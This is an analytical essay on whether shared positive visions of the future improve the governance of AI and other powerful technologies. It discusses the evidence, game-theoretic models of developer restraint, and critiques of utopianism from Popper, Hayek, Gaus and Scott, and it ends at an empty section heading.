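# Shared visions of the future and the exploitation of fear in governing powerful technologies

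## What is claimed and what would count as evidence

In debates over how to govern technology, a shared vision of the future is a description of a future that groups with different interests endorse and know one another to endorse. Sociologists have argued since the 1950s that societies with such a vision do better than those without one. Over the past decade, the argument has entered discussions of artificial intelligence. Many researchers, foundations and columnists now hold that people cannot guide AI toward a good outcome until they have described one. Some add that, until then, people can exploit the fear of AI to gain votes or power. Others distrust the idea, often because of the harm done in pursuit of grand visions in the twentieth century.

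Writers differ in how strongly they claim that a good future depends on a positive vision. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI*, conclude that we "cannot create a positive future without a vision of what it looks like". This claim treats a vision as necessary, so a single good outcome that nobody had pictured in advance would refute it. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill argues more cautiously that without a positive vision, people risk defaulting to whatever markets and geopolitics produce, with little reason to expect anything close to the best result available. Because his claim is about the odds, no single case can refute it.

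### Terms

A vision is an explicit description of a future that its authors want, while a forecast is a claim about what will happen, whether or not anyone wants it. People often confuse the two. Schneier and Sanders cite a Pew study in which 56% of AI experts predicted positive effects on society, which is a forecast. An expert could make that prediction without being able to describe any feature of that society, and an expert who expects disaster could have a detailed picture of the future she would prefer. A rough way to distinguish a vision from a forecast is to ask what the author would do on learning that the described future is not coming. A forecaster would revise the forecast, while someone with a vision would look for another way to bring that future about.

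A scenario is a coherent story about what could happen, and its author doesn't have to want or expect it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technology, sponsors both scenarios and visions. Its *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* includes 13 scenarios of advanced AI changing the world for better or worse, and a 2022 competition for detailed accounts of desirable futures.

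A numerical target names a quantity and a date. A government can meet a target for emissions or computing capacity without any idea of what the country should be like afterwards, and many visions contain no number. Some official goals fall between the two. In 2000 the European Union resolved to become "the most competitive and dynamic knowledge-driven economy by 2010", which set a deadline, but people would first have to agree on how to measure success. A few years later, in the research proposal *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling reported a growing suspicion in Europe that the goal was largely rhetorical.

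A vision of the future is shared only if the groups that hold it know that the others hold it too. Ten groups could privately want the same future while each believed the other nine wanted something else, and none of them would act as if it had allies. The agreement must also extend beyond a list of signatories. A coalition of 23 people from different regions, sectors and political camps backed Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (2026). That is a real attempt at breadth, but the signatories can agree on something that the groups they come from have never heard of.

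Steering means changing which technologies people build, how fast, under what rules or for whose benefit, compared with what would otherwise have happened. Most of the difficulty in this subject comes from that comparison.

An opportunist is a political actor who uses a fear or crisis to gain power, money or votes beyond what dealing with the threat requires. Whether the label fits therefore depends on how large the threat is. *AI moral panic demands leadership, not pandering* (The Alpena News, 2026), published before the 2026 American midterm elections, accuses both parties of making AI their "weaponized bogeyman" because voters liked neither party. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) instead accuses technology leaders of telling the public that a godlike AI is inevitable and that only they can keep everyone safe from it. A reader who expects an AI catastrophe probably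 won't consider the politicians opportunists, while a reader who thinks the danger is hype may apply the label to both groups. Anyone counting opportunists needs an estimate of the threat that does not come from the accusers.

### Three claims that can fail separately

Advocates usually offer a package. Taken apart, it contains three claims:

1. An explicit vision improves the governance of a powerful technology.
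2. A vision does this only if groups with different interests endorse it.
3. Where no such vision exists, opportunists have more room to exploit fear.

A government might well need a vision to choose its priorities, even if having one doesn't stop frightened voters from following a demagogue. A vision might also calm the public without improving regulation.

Gabriel Unger, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, makes the clearest case for broad endorsement in an essay that Wladawsky-Berger (2026) summarises. Unger asks for a "compelling shared vision" of an economy with transformative AI that will excite ordinary people. In Unger's account, technologists already have a vision, but it repels people. An unsympathetic critic would describe it as a life in which you have no real job, live on a basic income and talk to AI companions, while your children's AI writes book reports that the teacher's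 AI grades. Unger says many self-described optimists promote the same thing in slightly different words, unaware that "their utopia is other people's dystopia".

This supports broad endorsement less than it seems to, because a vision that few people liked has also steered a great deal. Rudolf and Florence, in an essay on the possible benefits of AI, recall that the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI set them up explicitly as moonshot projects to build artificial general intelligence, and that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind spoke of solving intelligence and then using it "to solve everything else". Neither company waited for the public to agree. If narrow visions can change what gets built on that scale, the claim about endorsement has to rest on the word "improves", since a vision that only its creators hold may steer technology toward what suits them. Testing that claim requires a standard for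 better and worse governance that is independent of the vision, because otherwise every vision that comes true would count as an improvement.

The claim is that opportunists exploit fear more easily in countries without a shared vision of the future. A demagogue's victory in a frightened country without such a vision is weak evidence for this unless demagogues do worse in equally frightened countries that have a shared vision. Defenders of the claim seldom make that comparison.

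### How the idea developed

The Dutch sociologist Fred Polak made the most ambitious version of this claim in *De toekomst is verleden tijd*, published in two volumes in 1955. Elise Boulding's English translation, *The Image of the Future*, followed in 1961, and an abridged edition in 1973. Polak held that people's images of the future influence the present, just as the past does. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Polak, Fred*, he tried to demonstrate this across all of Western history, from classical Greece through the Renaissance, the Reformation and the Enlightenment to parliamentary democracy. He argued that positive images of the future preceded and accompanied every great period of change, and guided it. He also concluded that when a culture's image of the future decays, the culture decays too.

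In Polak's best-known passage, quoted in *The Nature of True Freedom III* (2021), the rise and fall of images "precedes or accompanies" the rise and fall of cultures. An image that precedes a golden age might have caused it, but one that only accompanies it might be a symptom, since people in rich and victorious societies have good reason to write cheerfully about the future. Polak's book is a rich source of hypotheses but a weak test of them, partly because he knew how each story ended before he looked for its image, and because his evidence relies on what literate elites left behind.

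The worry about opportunists dates from the same period. *The Nature of True Freedom III* cites Polak alongside two refugees from Nazi Germany. The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm wrote that the despair of people who live like automatons makes them ready to follow any leader who promises excitement and gives their lives an apparent meaning, and he called this despair "fertile soil for the political purposes of Fascism". Hannah Arendt, describing how totalitarianism arose, wrote of a loss of purpose in the years after the First World War. Both were interpreting a single catastrophe that they had lived through. Their accounts also complicate the claim they helped to inspire, because the fascists had a vivid image of the future and millions came to share it. On Fromm's account, the danger lies in an emptiness that any vision can fill, so whether a shared vision offers protection depends on which vision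 it is.

Later scholars asked the more modest question of how particular countries picture the future they expect from science, and what follows from those pictures. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology at Harvard, and her colleague Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginary" in 2009. Their paper *Containing the Atom* (2009) compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American officials presented the state as the responsible regulator of a technology that might get out of control and so had to be contained. In South Korea the dominant picture was "atoms for development", in which nuclear power was part of building the nation. Jasanoff and Kim argued that these pictures underpinned very different responses to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and to the anti-nuclear movement.

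That difference has other possible explanations. South Korea imports almost all its fuel, and its government was authoritarian until 1987, after both accidents had happened. It might have kept building reactors for those reasons, whatever future its officials imagined.

In 2015 Jasanoff redefined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people believe they can reach through science and technology. The new definition allowed companies and social movements, as well as nations, to have imaginaries. Unlike a vision in the sense used here, an imaginary may never have been written down, so researchers reconstruct it from laws, speeches and budgets. Jasanoff and colleagues also deliberately combine vision and forecast, describing imaginaries as accounts of futures that both can and ought to be attained.

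Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, in *Shaping the future* (2025), began with 1,823 publications that cited the founding texts on imaginaries and narrowed them to 306 articles that made substantial use of the concept. The articles appeared in 150 journals. Energy was the most common topic, and nuclear power was the most common kind of energy studied. Hendriks and colleagues place this work in the interpretive tradition of social science, whose practitioners ask what a future means to people and how it enters politics. Jasanoff and colleagues' original proposal started from the premise that imaginaries can shape designs, direct public money and justify leaving some citizens out. Few researchers in this tradition set out to measure whether a country with one imaginary governed better than it would have with another, so the 306 articles should not be counted as tests of whether visions work.

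The philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord came to the subject from the study of human extinction. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), they wanted a better definition of an existential catastrophe and proposed "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is the value of each possible future multiplied by its probability, all added together. The opposite, an existential eucatastrophe (J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale), is an event after which expected value is much higher than before. Existential hope is the chance of such an event.

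Cotton-Barratt and Ord's main example is a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves only a slight chance of escape. If, for illustration, a free future is worth 100, a future under the regime is worth 0, and the chance of escape is one in ten, the takeover cuts expected value from 100 to 10, which is a catastrophe. If people then escape, expected value rises back to 100, which is a eucatastrophe. If they instead lose their last chance of escape, it falls from 10 to 0, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord count as a second catastrophe.

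Existential hope in its original sense is a probability, and one can raise it without a vision of the good future. "Value" in the definition stands for whatever we care about and is left unspecified on purpose. The phrase was later used more loosely. In a forum post on positive futures, elteerkers, who works at the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes beneficial technology, and Skoglund note that the institute uses it for a generally hopeful way of looking ahead and offers cryopreservation and safe fusion energy as possible eucatastrophes. They report that Cotton-Barratt would not count even the automation of all the labour needed to give everyone a comfortable life, because its effect on the very long run is unclear.

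By 2018 the wider sense had merged with the older idea of a common goal. In *Planning for Existential Hope*, Conn (2018) wrote for the Future of Life Institute that society must first determine what its collective future should be. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, complained there that people had made technology powerful and "neglected the steering and the destination". Allison Duettmann, who created the website existentialhope.com, hoped to generate common knowledge that would help people coordinate. That is close to the definition of a shared vision given above, which requires that people know what others want.

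In October 2025, Schneier, a security technologist, and Sanders, a data scientist, added a mechanism. They fear that scientists who see only harm in AI will treat it as a lost cause and "sit out" the process of shaping it, although they are among the people best placed to influence it. They cite a 2023 survey of 232 scientists, in which concern about generative AI in daily life outweighed excitement by nearly three to one, and the gloom they meet in fields from drug discovery to public health. But the survey measured how scientists felt about AI, not whether they had withdrawn from shaping it. Gloomy scientists might just as well get more involved. Schneier and Sanders are themselves involved, although they spend most of their time writing about what needs reforming in AI. Their positive vision is also rather thin by the definition used here. It lists promising applications, such as translation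 for neglected languages and the prediction of protein structures, and four things to do: reform the industry, resist harmful uses, use AI responsibly and renovate institutions. It doesn't describe the society these actions would lead to.

The disagreement is about more than optimism and pessimism. Tegmark and Unger want a long-term goal. MacAskill would settle for a good next stage, a "viatopia" from which later generations can choose for themselves. Followers of the philosopher Karl Popper would solve the most urgent problems one by one, without an overall vision. Many people who work on catastrophic risk think warnings matter more than any of this, since extinction would rule out every good future. Rudolf and Florence reply that warnings can backfire: Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said that he became interested in AI through Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the people who warn about it most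 insistently. Elteerkers and Skoglund, who favour more hopeful talk, concede that it might also backfire by exciting people into developing technology without restraint.

### The missing counterfactual

Apollo is the obvious example of a vision that worked. President Kennedy announced the goal of a Moon landing in 1961 and astronauts landed in 1969, but in between Congress spent heavily and the Soviet Union was racing to get there first. Perhaps the vision caused the success, or perhaps rivalry would have led Congress to fund the project anyway. To find out, we would have to compare the 1960s with a version that had the same funding and Soviet competition but no speech.

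In statistical terms, the effect of a vision is Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is how things turned out with the vision and Y(0) is how they would have turned out without it. Only Y(1) is observable. This is also a problem when judging failures, since a vision that ended badly may have made things worse or may have been attached to a project that would have failed anyway. Crediting optimism in general is just as difficult. Wladawsky-Berger notes that Western enthusiasm for technology was at its height during the nuclear arms race, but that coincidence alone cannot show whether hope failed to make people careful or helped them get through it.

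The available kinds of evidence differ mostly in what they substitute for the missing success rate. Case histories use traces of a vision's influence. A historian can check whether the vision came before or after the money, whether officials appealed to it when they turned down an alternative, and whether the programme kept its funding once the rivalry cooled. The answers can make a causal account much more or less believable. Case histories can also test the strong claim that a good future is impossible without a vision, since one well-documented exception would refute it. They cannot give a success rate, because authors choose cases they have heard of, and few people have heard of the visions that failed.

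Observational data, meaning records of many countries or many goals over time, can supply a rate. But governments choose which goals to adopt, and they tend to choose ones they would have met anyway. For a country's progress to count as evidence that a goal had an effect, it should at least be faster than before the country signed up, and faster than in similar countries that did not sign. Even then, the cause may be something else that changed in the same year.

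Only experiments really solve the problem of not knowing how the same people would have responded to a different text. If a researcher randomly assigns people to read a hopeful text or a frightening one, the two groups differ, on average, only in what they read, so each group's responses can be used to estimate how the other group would have responded to the same text. But these experiments typically measure what individuals feel or intend shortly after reading a page or watching a film, whereas legislatures and companies steer technologies over years. Researchers also can't randomly assign shared visions of AI to countries.

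The claim about endorsement assumes that a vision has wide support, which surveys can establish. Most surveys ask people what they expect, and some ask what they want. To meet the definition of a shared vision, they must also ask what people think everybody else wants. Without that answer, a poll showing 80% support is evidence of agreement but not of a shared vision.

Researchers can study documents to find out what governments and companies have committed to paper, and to check MacAskill's assertion that "almost no one has articulated a positive vision" for what comes after superintelligence. Documents are much weaker evidence of whether anyone believes the words or acts on them. Jasanoff and colleagues discuss Hwang Woo-Suk, a celebrated South Korean scientist who fabricated claims to have produced stem cells from cloned human embryos. In one poll, nearly 70% of South Koreans still wanted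 to give his team a second chance if it really had the "indigenous technology" to produce cloned embryos. Jasanoff and colleagues interpret this as a sign that national aspiration influenced how people judged the scandal. Their interpretation is plausible and fits the official language of "next-generation growth engine industries", but something else, such as pride in a national hero, could explain both the poll result and the slogan.

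Theory can show that a mechanism could work, given certain assumptions about what people want and what they know of one another, and can identify which observations would count against that mechanism. The other methods are needed to find out how often the assumptions hold.

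## Theory: how a shared vision could help, and how it could do harm

A shared vision of the future could change what companies and governments do in three ways. It could change what rivals expect of one another, help a government decide which problem to tackle first, or persuade rivals that they would gain more by sharing than by fighting. Critics argue that people who start with an attractive vision can end up coercing others, or can end up worse off than if they had muddled through.

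### Coordination

In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling asked people in New Haven, Connecticut, where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City if neither could contact the other and no place or time had been named. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling called such answers focal points, meaning options that people pick because each expects the others to pick them. Each person could imagine the other thinking of Grand Central, even though it was probably not the most pleasant place to wait.

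A published vision could help companies or governments that would like to hold back a dangerous technology but don't want to be the only ones. Each would have to know that the others had endorsed the vision. Ideally this would be common knowledge, meaning that each also knows that the others know it, and so on. People can gain common knowledge of a text by watching one another sign it, but not by reading it in private.

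Suppose two developers of a dangerous technology each choose between restraint and racing. The table gives the payoff to one of them.

| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each party prefers to restrain if it expects the other to. Let p be the probability one developer assigns to the other restraining. Restraint then has an expected payoff of 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p, and racing has an expected payoff of 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 2/3.

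A developer that puts the probability p of its rival showing restraint at 0.5 will race, since racing has an expected payoff of 2.5 and restraint has 2. If the rival reasons the same way, each will see its pessimism confirmed. If a joint declaration raises p to 0.8, restraint becomes the better choice, by 3.2 to 2.8, even though no law has passed and neither developer's preferences have changed. But a developer has reason to raise p only if its rival has also endorsed the declaration.

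Restraint gets harder with more parties. Suppose ten developers face this choice, and restraint is worthwhile for each only if all the others hold back. Each must then believe there is at least a two-thirds chance that the other nine will do so. If those nine decided independently, each developer would need to be nearly 96% confident in every one of the others. In practice, a public commitment that convinces one developer probably convinces several, which is a reason to prefer a visible joint agreement to separate private assurances.

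If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5 and nothing else changes, racing has an expected payoff of 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p. Restraint is then at least as good only when 4p ≥ 2 + 3p, which requires p ≥ 2 and is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. Even a developer that is certain of its rival's restraint gets more by racing, so both race and get 2 each. In this prisoner's dilemma, a vision without enforcement fails, however well each side knows that the other has endorsed it.

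More generally, if R is the payoff when both restrain and T is the payoff for racing alone, restraint pays when p ≥ 2/(2 + R − T), as long as T is less than R + 2. If a regulator can detect a lone racer and fine it 2, T falls from 5 back to 3 and the required probability returns to two-thirds. Raising R from 4 to 6 has the same effect on the required probability. So a vision could still work in the harder game if it made both developers care more about the future they would reach together, but that is much harder to achieve with a document than informing each developer of the other's intentions.

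Repeated interaction can also sustain restraint without a regulator. Suppose the developers make the same choice every year, and each responds to a single betrayal by racing for ever. A developer that races now gains 1 (5 instead of 4) and loses 2 in every later year. If it values each year at a fraction w of the year before, restraint is at least as good as racing when 2w/(1 − w) ≥ 1, or w is at least one-third. Two countries in a fishing dispute could easily meet this condition, but it may not hold for a race in AI, where a winner with a lasting advantage might never face another round.

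Schelling also noticed that simple limits make good focal points. In the Second World War the main European armies did not use gas against each other on the battlefield. Each side could understand "no gas" without discussing it, but a rule allowing some gas would have required them to agree on how much, where and against whom. People who think it is enough to agree on what to avoid can cite this example, since two developers can observe the same limit without wanting the same future. A picture of a good society is a poor focal point unless each developer can tell from it what to do on a particular day.

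### Setting priorities

A government facing several emergencies at once has to decide which to address first. In his essay on viatopia, published with Forethought in January 2026, MacAskill argues that solving the most urgent problem, then the next, stops working when many huge problems arrive together. His example is the choice between accelerating AI, to cure disease and create abundance sooner, and slowing it down to invest in wisdom, security and the ability to coordinate. Both are urgent, so someone who considers only urgency can't choose between them and, MacAskill fears, may pursue short-term wins at the expense of the long run.

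The approach he criticises has able defenders. In *Protopia*, Kelly (2026) sets out an idea he first named in 2011: a future slightly better than the present, by perhaps 1 or 2% a year, that is "more a direction than a destination". At 1% a year, any measure of improvement would double in about 70 years, without anyone having decided where society was going. Kelly thinks a world without problems would be dull, and is impossible because every useful invention creates new ones, as ships led to shipwrecks and cheap food to obesity. His rule for choosing what to do is to expand people's options and avoid reducing them, which supports investing in science and rules out starting wars. This gives incrementalists a rough way to set priorities, but it wouldn't settle whether to speed AI up or slow it down.

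The mathematician John von Neumann took a similar view in a 1955 essay on whether humanity could survive technology. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, quotes his conclusion that safety lies in "a long sequence of small, correct decisions" and that nobody could reasonably ask for a complete recipe in advance. Von Neumann wondered whether people would adjust fast enough, and Nielsen is more worried. He expects that science will one day discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that a small group could use to do catastrophic damage, and that superintelligent AI would bring that day closer. Piecemeal engineering depends on learning from failures, which is impossible when a failure leaves no survivors.

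This is a serious gap in the piecemeal approach, but a list of catastrophes might be enough to fill it. Much of MacAskill's argument may also require less than a vision, because a government can rank two policies if it has a standard for comparing them. Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, pointed out in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that knowing Everest is the highest mountain doesn't help us compare Kilimanjaro with McKinley. Similarly, a health ministry can rank treatments by the years of life they add per pound spent without having a view of the ideal hospital.

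A shared vision matters more when different futures require different choices early on. The forum post *What if AI development goes well* takes an example from a 2021 World Economic Forum report on how AI might change employment. If people want machines to do the dull jobs and leave the fulfilling ones to humans, developers should build AI that works alongside people. If people would rather not work at all, the government should consider a universal basic income. An official who judged each year's proposals only by whether they improved on last year's could spend a decade training workers for jobs the public didn't want to keep.

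### Bargaining over a much larger prize

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, uses the name "Paretotopia" for a range of outcomes in which every party makes very large gains. The term is part of his argument about what happens when rivals expect to become enormously richer, which he presented in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a 2018 talk in London. The name comes from the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

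The more total resources grow, the less harm a greedy partner does by taking most of them. Suppose two parties each own half a unit of resources. If the total grows by 50% and one party takes 90% of it, the other has only 0.15 units left, much less than it started with. If the total grows a thousandfold and one party takes 90%, the other has 100 units, 200 times what it started with.

When growth is large, a party also has less reason to try to take all of it. Drexler assumes for illustration that well-being rises with the logarithm of resources, so each tenfold increase adds the same amount, counted here as 1. If the economy grows a thousandfold, an equal share is worth 3 to each party, while taking all the growth and leaving the rival with what it has today is worth about 3.3. For a party that would keep only what it has today if it lost, fighting for all the growth would be worthwhile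 only if its chance of winning exceeded 91%. If the economy grows by 50%, that threshold is about 58%. Both figures leave out the damage from the fight.

In the assurance game, abundance makes joint restraint worth more relative to racing alone. Drexler (2024) argues in *Paretotopian goal alignment* that the prospect of abundance can reduce greed and conflict even if dividing the resources remains a zero-sum game. But this result depends heavily on the assumption that the value of resources grows logarithmically. Two states that each want to be the strongest can't both succeed, however rich they become. For people who care about rank, Drexler describes a world in which the billionaires stay on top and build starships while the poorest have "only" orbital spacecraft. That might satisfy a billionaire, but it is less likely to satisfy a general, because a rival state can use its new wealth to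 build weapons.

Drexler knows this, and says that we object to others having resources partly because they tend to use them at our expense. He hopes for systems so plainly defensive that they frighten nobody. Without them, states face a problem that the political scientist James Fearon described in 1995. Two states may both prefer a bargain to a war and still fight, because the one whose power is growing can't credibly promise to honour the bargain later. A thousandfold expansion that reached one country a year before others would be an extreme case of this problem.

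The parties must also believe in the abundance before it arrives. Drexler complained in 2018 that the technologies serious people found credible and those that physics and engineering made realistic were "disjoint sets". A commenter on the post about AI going well had the same worry about descriptions of ideal AI governance. The commenter imagines telling an educated subject of a medieval monarchy about a secular democracy in which women vote and people talk through glowing machines. Any accurate description of life after advanced AI may sound at least as odd to us. Drexler proposes that groups outside government patiently discuss milder versions of the idea and draft agreements, so that when events discredit business as usual, a plan is ready and everyone knows that everyone else knows about it.

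Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, included this kind of work in the study of AI. His *AI Governance* (2018) divides the field into the technical landscape, politics and "ideal governance", the study of what structures people would create for the transition to advanced AI if they could. He imagines a laboratory that sees a way to reach superhuman ability in areas such as persuasion, cyber-operations or AI research within 6 to 24 months. He asks what vision, plans and organisations would stop firms and countries from racing for short-sighted advantage, and what would reassure groups "so that they do not act out of fear".

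Those questions connect bargaining with coordination, since a party that fears being left with nothing will race even if it would accept a fair share. In slides for a talk the following year, Dafoe (2019) listed "appealing positive visions" under ideal governance, beside institutional design and norm building. He treated translating long-term goals into near-term policy as a separate task. His agenda puts much more weight on institutions than on visions. It deliberately focuses on extreme risks because, he reasoned, risks are often more urgent than opportunities, markets are less likely to deal with them, and many people mind a loss more than they value a gain.

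### Violence, ruthless leaders and the usefulness of an enemy

In a 1947 lecture, Karl Popper called utopianism an "all too attractive theory" that "leads to violence". He argued that a utopian must settle on an ideal society first, because each later step has value only as a step towards it. He held that no experiment or proof can show which ideal is right, so two people with different ideals can't settle the matter by argument. Because each wants to rebuild the whole of society, they can't both have their way, and one side has to convert the other or crush it.

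Building the ideal society will also take longer than a lifetime. The rulers have to stop the next generation from changing its mind, so they suppress criticism, and then they no longer hear when the plan goes wrong. Popper wanted governments to reform one institution at a time, so that people could see which change caused which result and undo mistakes easily.

A vision that groups with different interests have freely endorsed has fewer opponents to suppress at the start. But people change their minds, and a government that has spent twenty years on a vision will be tempted to treat second thoughts as sabotage. *What if AI development goes well* replies to Popper that a utopia need not be treated as a fixed plan, because people can revise it when they think of something better. That is true of a utopia in an essay, but much less true once the vision has become a railway or a state ministry,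 whose staff and suppliers will defend the old version.

The forum post is more persuasive on whether a utopia must force everyone into the same life. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) whether one kind of life could be best for Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and several dozen others, and clearly thought not. A vision can allow for such differences by describing institutions without prescribing how people live privately. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI and long-term risks, polled people on several short descriptions of utopias, and one built around personal freedom did much better than the less liberal ones. Because respondents were choosing among descriptions Karnofsky had written, the poll shows that the idea of freedom appeals to people but leaves open whether they agree on what it requires.

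Friedrich Hayek, an economist who had also left Vienna, asked who would end up running such a project. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he argued that a single economic plan requires a ranking of everything people want, and that no free society has one. A majority may agree that there should be a plan but not agree on which one. Parliament then argues without acting, and the public begins to ask for someone who can get things done.

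That person needs a large and disciplined following, and Hayek gave reasons why it would probably not consist of the best people. Educated people differ in their tastes and opinions, so a big group that agrees on everything has to form around simpler views. A leader can add people who have no firm convictions and will accept whatever they hear often enough. People also find it easier to agree on a negative programme, such as hatred of an enemy or envy of the better off, than on any positive task. The plan will also demand acts that decent people refuse to do, which creates careers for those willing to do them.

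If Hayek is right, trying to create a shared vision could itself bring opportunists to power, because leaders who try to unite a country behind one plan would need an enemy. This reverses the usual claim about visions and opportunists. Later governments did use enemies in this way, but the theory is too strong if it implies that the result is inevitable. After 1945 the British Labour government nationalised coal and the railways, then lost an election in 1951 and left office. Hayek was also criticising central direction of the economy, and a government can endorse a vision of clean energy or safe AI while leaving most decisions to others.

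Popper thought people could agree more easily on concrete evils, such as hunger and unemployment, than on an ideal, and he took this as a reason to fight evils first. Hayek similarly saw that people could agree more easily on whom to hate, but he drew a different lesson. Agreeing only on what to avoid can therefore lead people to fight a danger together or to turn on a group, depending largely on whether they describe the danger as something that might happen or as a group that is to blame.

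### What planners cannot know

Hayek and Popper worried mainly about power, but the philosopher Gerald Gaus argued in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) that visions would cause trouble even in a society of well-meaning people. He pictured possible societies as a landscape in which height stands for justice. If the ground rises steadily towards a single summit, nobody needs to know where the summit is, because any step uphill leads there. If the landscape is rugged, a step uphill may lead to a minor peak, and the way to the highest one may go down first. Only then would a map of the ideal be useful. But people know most about societies similar to their own, so the map is least reliable at the distances where they would need it.

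In a rugged landscape, people who follow an ideal must sometimes pass up a sure improvement. For example, the present society might score 50, and a nearby reform would certainly raise it to 60. The ideal, worth 100, lies in the other direction, and a failed attempt to reach it leaves society at 30. If p is the chance of success, the attempt has the better expected result when 100p + 30(1 − p) is greater than 60, which requires p to be above about 43%. Nobody can estimate that chance well for a society unlike any that has existed, and believers in an ideal tend to overestimate it, as the early promoters of nuclear power did.

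Gaus's argument assumes that people can choose a sure improvement and keep society close to its present form. If AI is going to transform the economy whatever anyone prefers, they won't have that option. A shared vision of a less familiar future would then be more valuable, but no more accurate.

The political scientist James C. Scott described a more practical kind of ignorance in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). From the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony replaced mixed woodland with rows of Norway spruce, which officials could easily count and sell. The first generation of trees grew well. Later ones did much worse, because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth, dead wood and animals that kept the soil fertile, which their accounts left out. Scott thought planners made the same mistake with people when they ignored what farmers and townspeople knew from experience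 about their own land and neighbourhoods, partly because that knowledge is hard to write down.

Scott argued that the worst disasters require officials who want society to be simple enough to administer, great confidence in scientific design, a government prepared to use force, and a public too weak to resist. A vision supplies only the confidence. In a country with a free press and a hostile opposition, equally confident planners may do less damage, such as building an ugly housing estate, and then be voted out. Broad endorsement of a vision helps prevent these disasters only if it includes people with local knowledge, because a hundred organisations with offices in the capital could back a farming plan that any farmer would reject.

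### Aiming for a better position

MacAskill accepts much of this. He says utopianism has a bad record and that any utopia designed today would probably look abhorrent to wiser descendants. His alternative, viatopia, is an intermediate stage in which a society may not know what the best future looks like but is well placed to reach something close to it. He compares it to the situation of a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life but can tell that a good education will keep her options open, and to that of lost travellers who climb to higher ground to look around.

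MacAskill describes the higher ground by borrowing the philosopher John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", things that a rational person wants whatever else she wants, such as health and freedom of thought. He suggests that societies might have primary goods too: material abundance, scientific knowledge, gains from trade, the ability to avoid war, and very low levels of catastrophic risk. He adds conditions that would help a society choose well later, which are keeping many futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values, and arranging public debate so that better arguments win over time. One form of viatopia would be the "long reflection", an earlier idea of his and Toby Ord's in which a safe and stable world takes time to debate what a good life is.

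This is a good reply to Popper's point about rival ideals, because people with different ideals could want the same waystation. It answers Hayek's point about power less well. MacAskill also wants enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the viatopian structures, and someone will have to decide when a structure deserves that protection. A companion essay, Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, lists measures to keep options open, including preventing autocracy after the arrival of human-level AI, delaying decisions about who governs space, and trying to slow the growth in AI's abilities. Several of these measures need a strong authority. The most reassuring item on the list is that new global arrangements should be explicitly temporary, which would at least oblige a government to seek their renewal.

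Gaus's objection to ideals also applies to viatopia. Slowing AI to gain wisdom and security delays some cures, which gives up a sure improvement for an uncertain one. MacAskill's complaint about short-term wins and Gaus's complaint about ideals concern the same tradeoff from opposite sides, and only an estimate of the odds can settle which of them is right in a given case.

The harder problem is that what makes viatopia safe also makes it a weak tool for coordination. A company can't use "preserve options" to decide whether to train its next model. A piecemeal reformer would also pursue abundance, science, trade and peace, so apart from the speed of AI, it's difficult to name many decisions on which the two approaches would differ. By contrast, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes the benefits of powerful AI in detail in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), on the grounds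 that a concrete vision does more for discussion than a hedged and abstract one. He also warns against seeing companies as "unilaterally shaping the world" and against treating technological goals in religious terms. These warnings are sensible, though a reader might wonder how far the head of such a company can follow them.

In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, the Cambridge philosopher Stephen Cave (2026) defends the word "utopia", which MacAskill drops. He argues that averting apocalypse is not enough and that people must decide which transformations they want from AI. Drawing on the turmoil of the twentieth century, he proposes a pragmatic utopianism of "humility and hope". Like MacAskill, he emphasizes the conditions for human flourishing, and he looks at how AI could help establish them. The essay's publisher is the DeepMind Institute, a platform started by researchers at Google and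 Google DeepMind, which says its essays do not represent Google's official view.

Humility is a good answer to Gaus's complaint about overconfidence but a weaker one to Hayek, because a ruthless successor can use a vision that a humble author wrote. *Limiting the Dangers of Utopian Hope* finds a model for combining hope with humility in some strands of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought, whose believers kept their faith in a perfect world while admitting how little they knew about it. Other strands produced Thomas Müntzer, the preacher who led German peasants into a battle they had no chance of winning in 1525. Both kinds of believer were hopeful, and it isn't obvious how a government could ensure it got the humble kind.

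Some defenders of utopia want to use it in ways that hardly require a government. The sociologist Ruth Levitas argues that imagining a different society draws attention to the need for change and offers a direction for it. McManus (2026), in *Utopia and the socialist imagination*, praises utopian writers who offer "hope without guarantees". The critics' arguments have little force against a utopia that people use to criticise the present. But such a utopia also does little to help the two developers in the assurance game, who each need to know what the other will do next month.

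### Agreeing on measures and leaving the reasons alone

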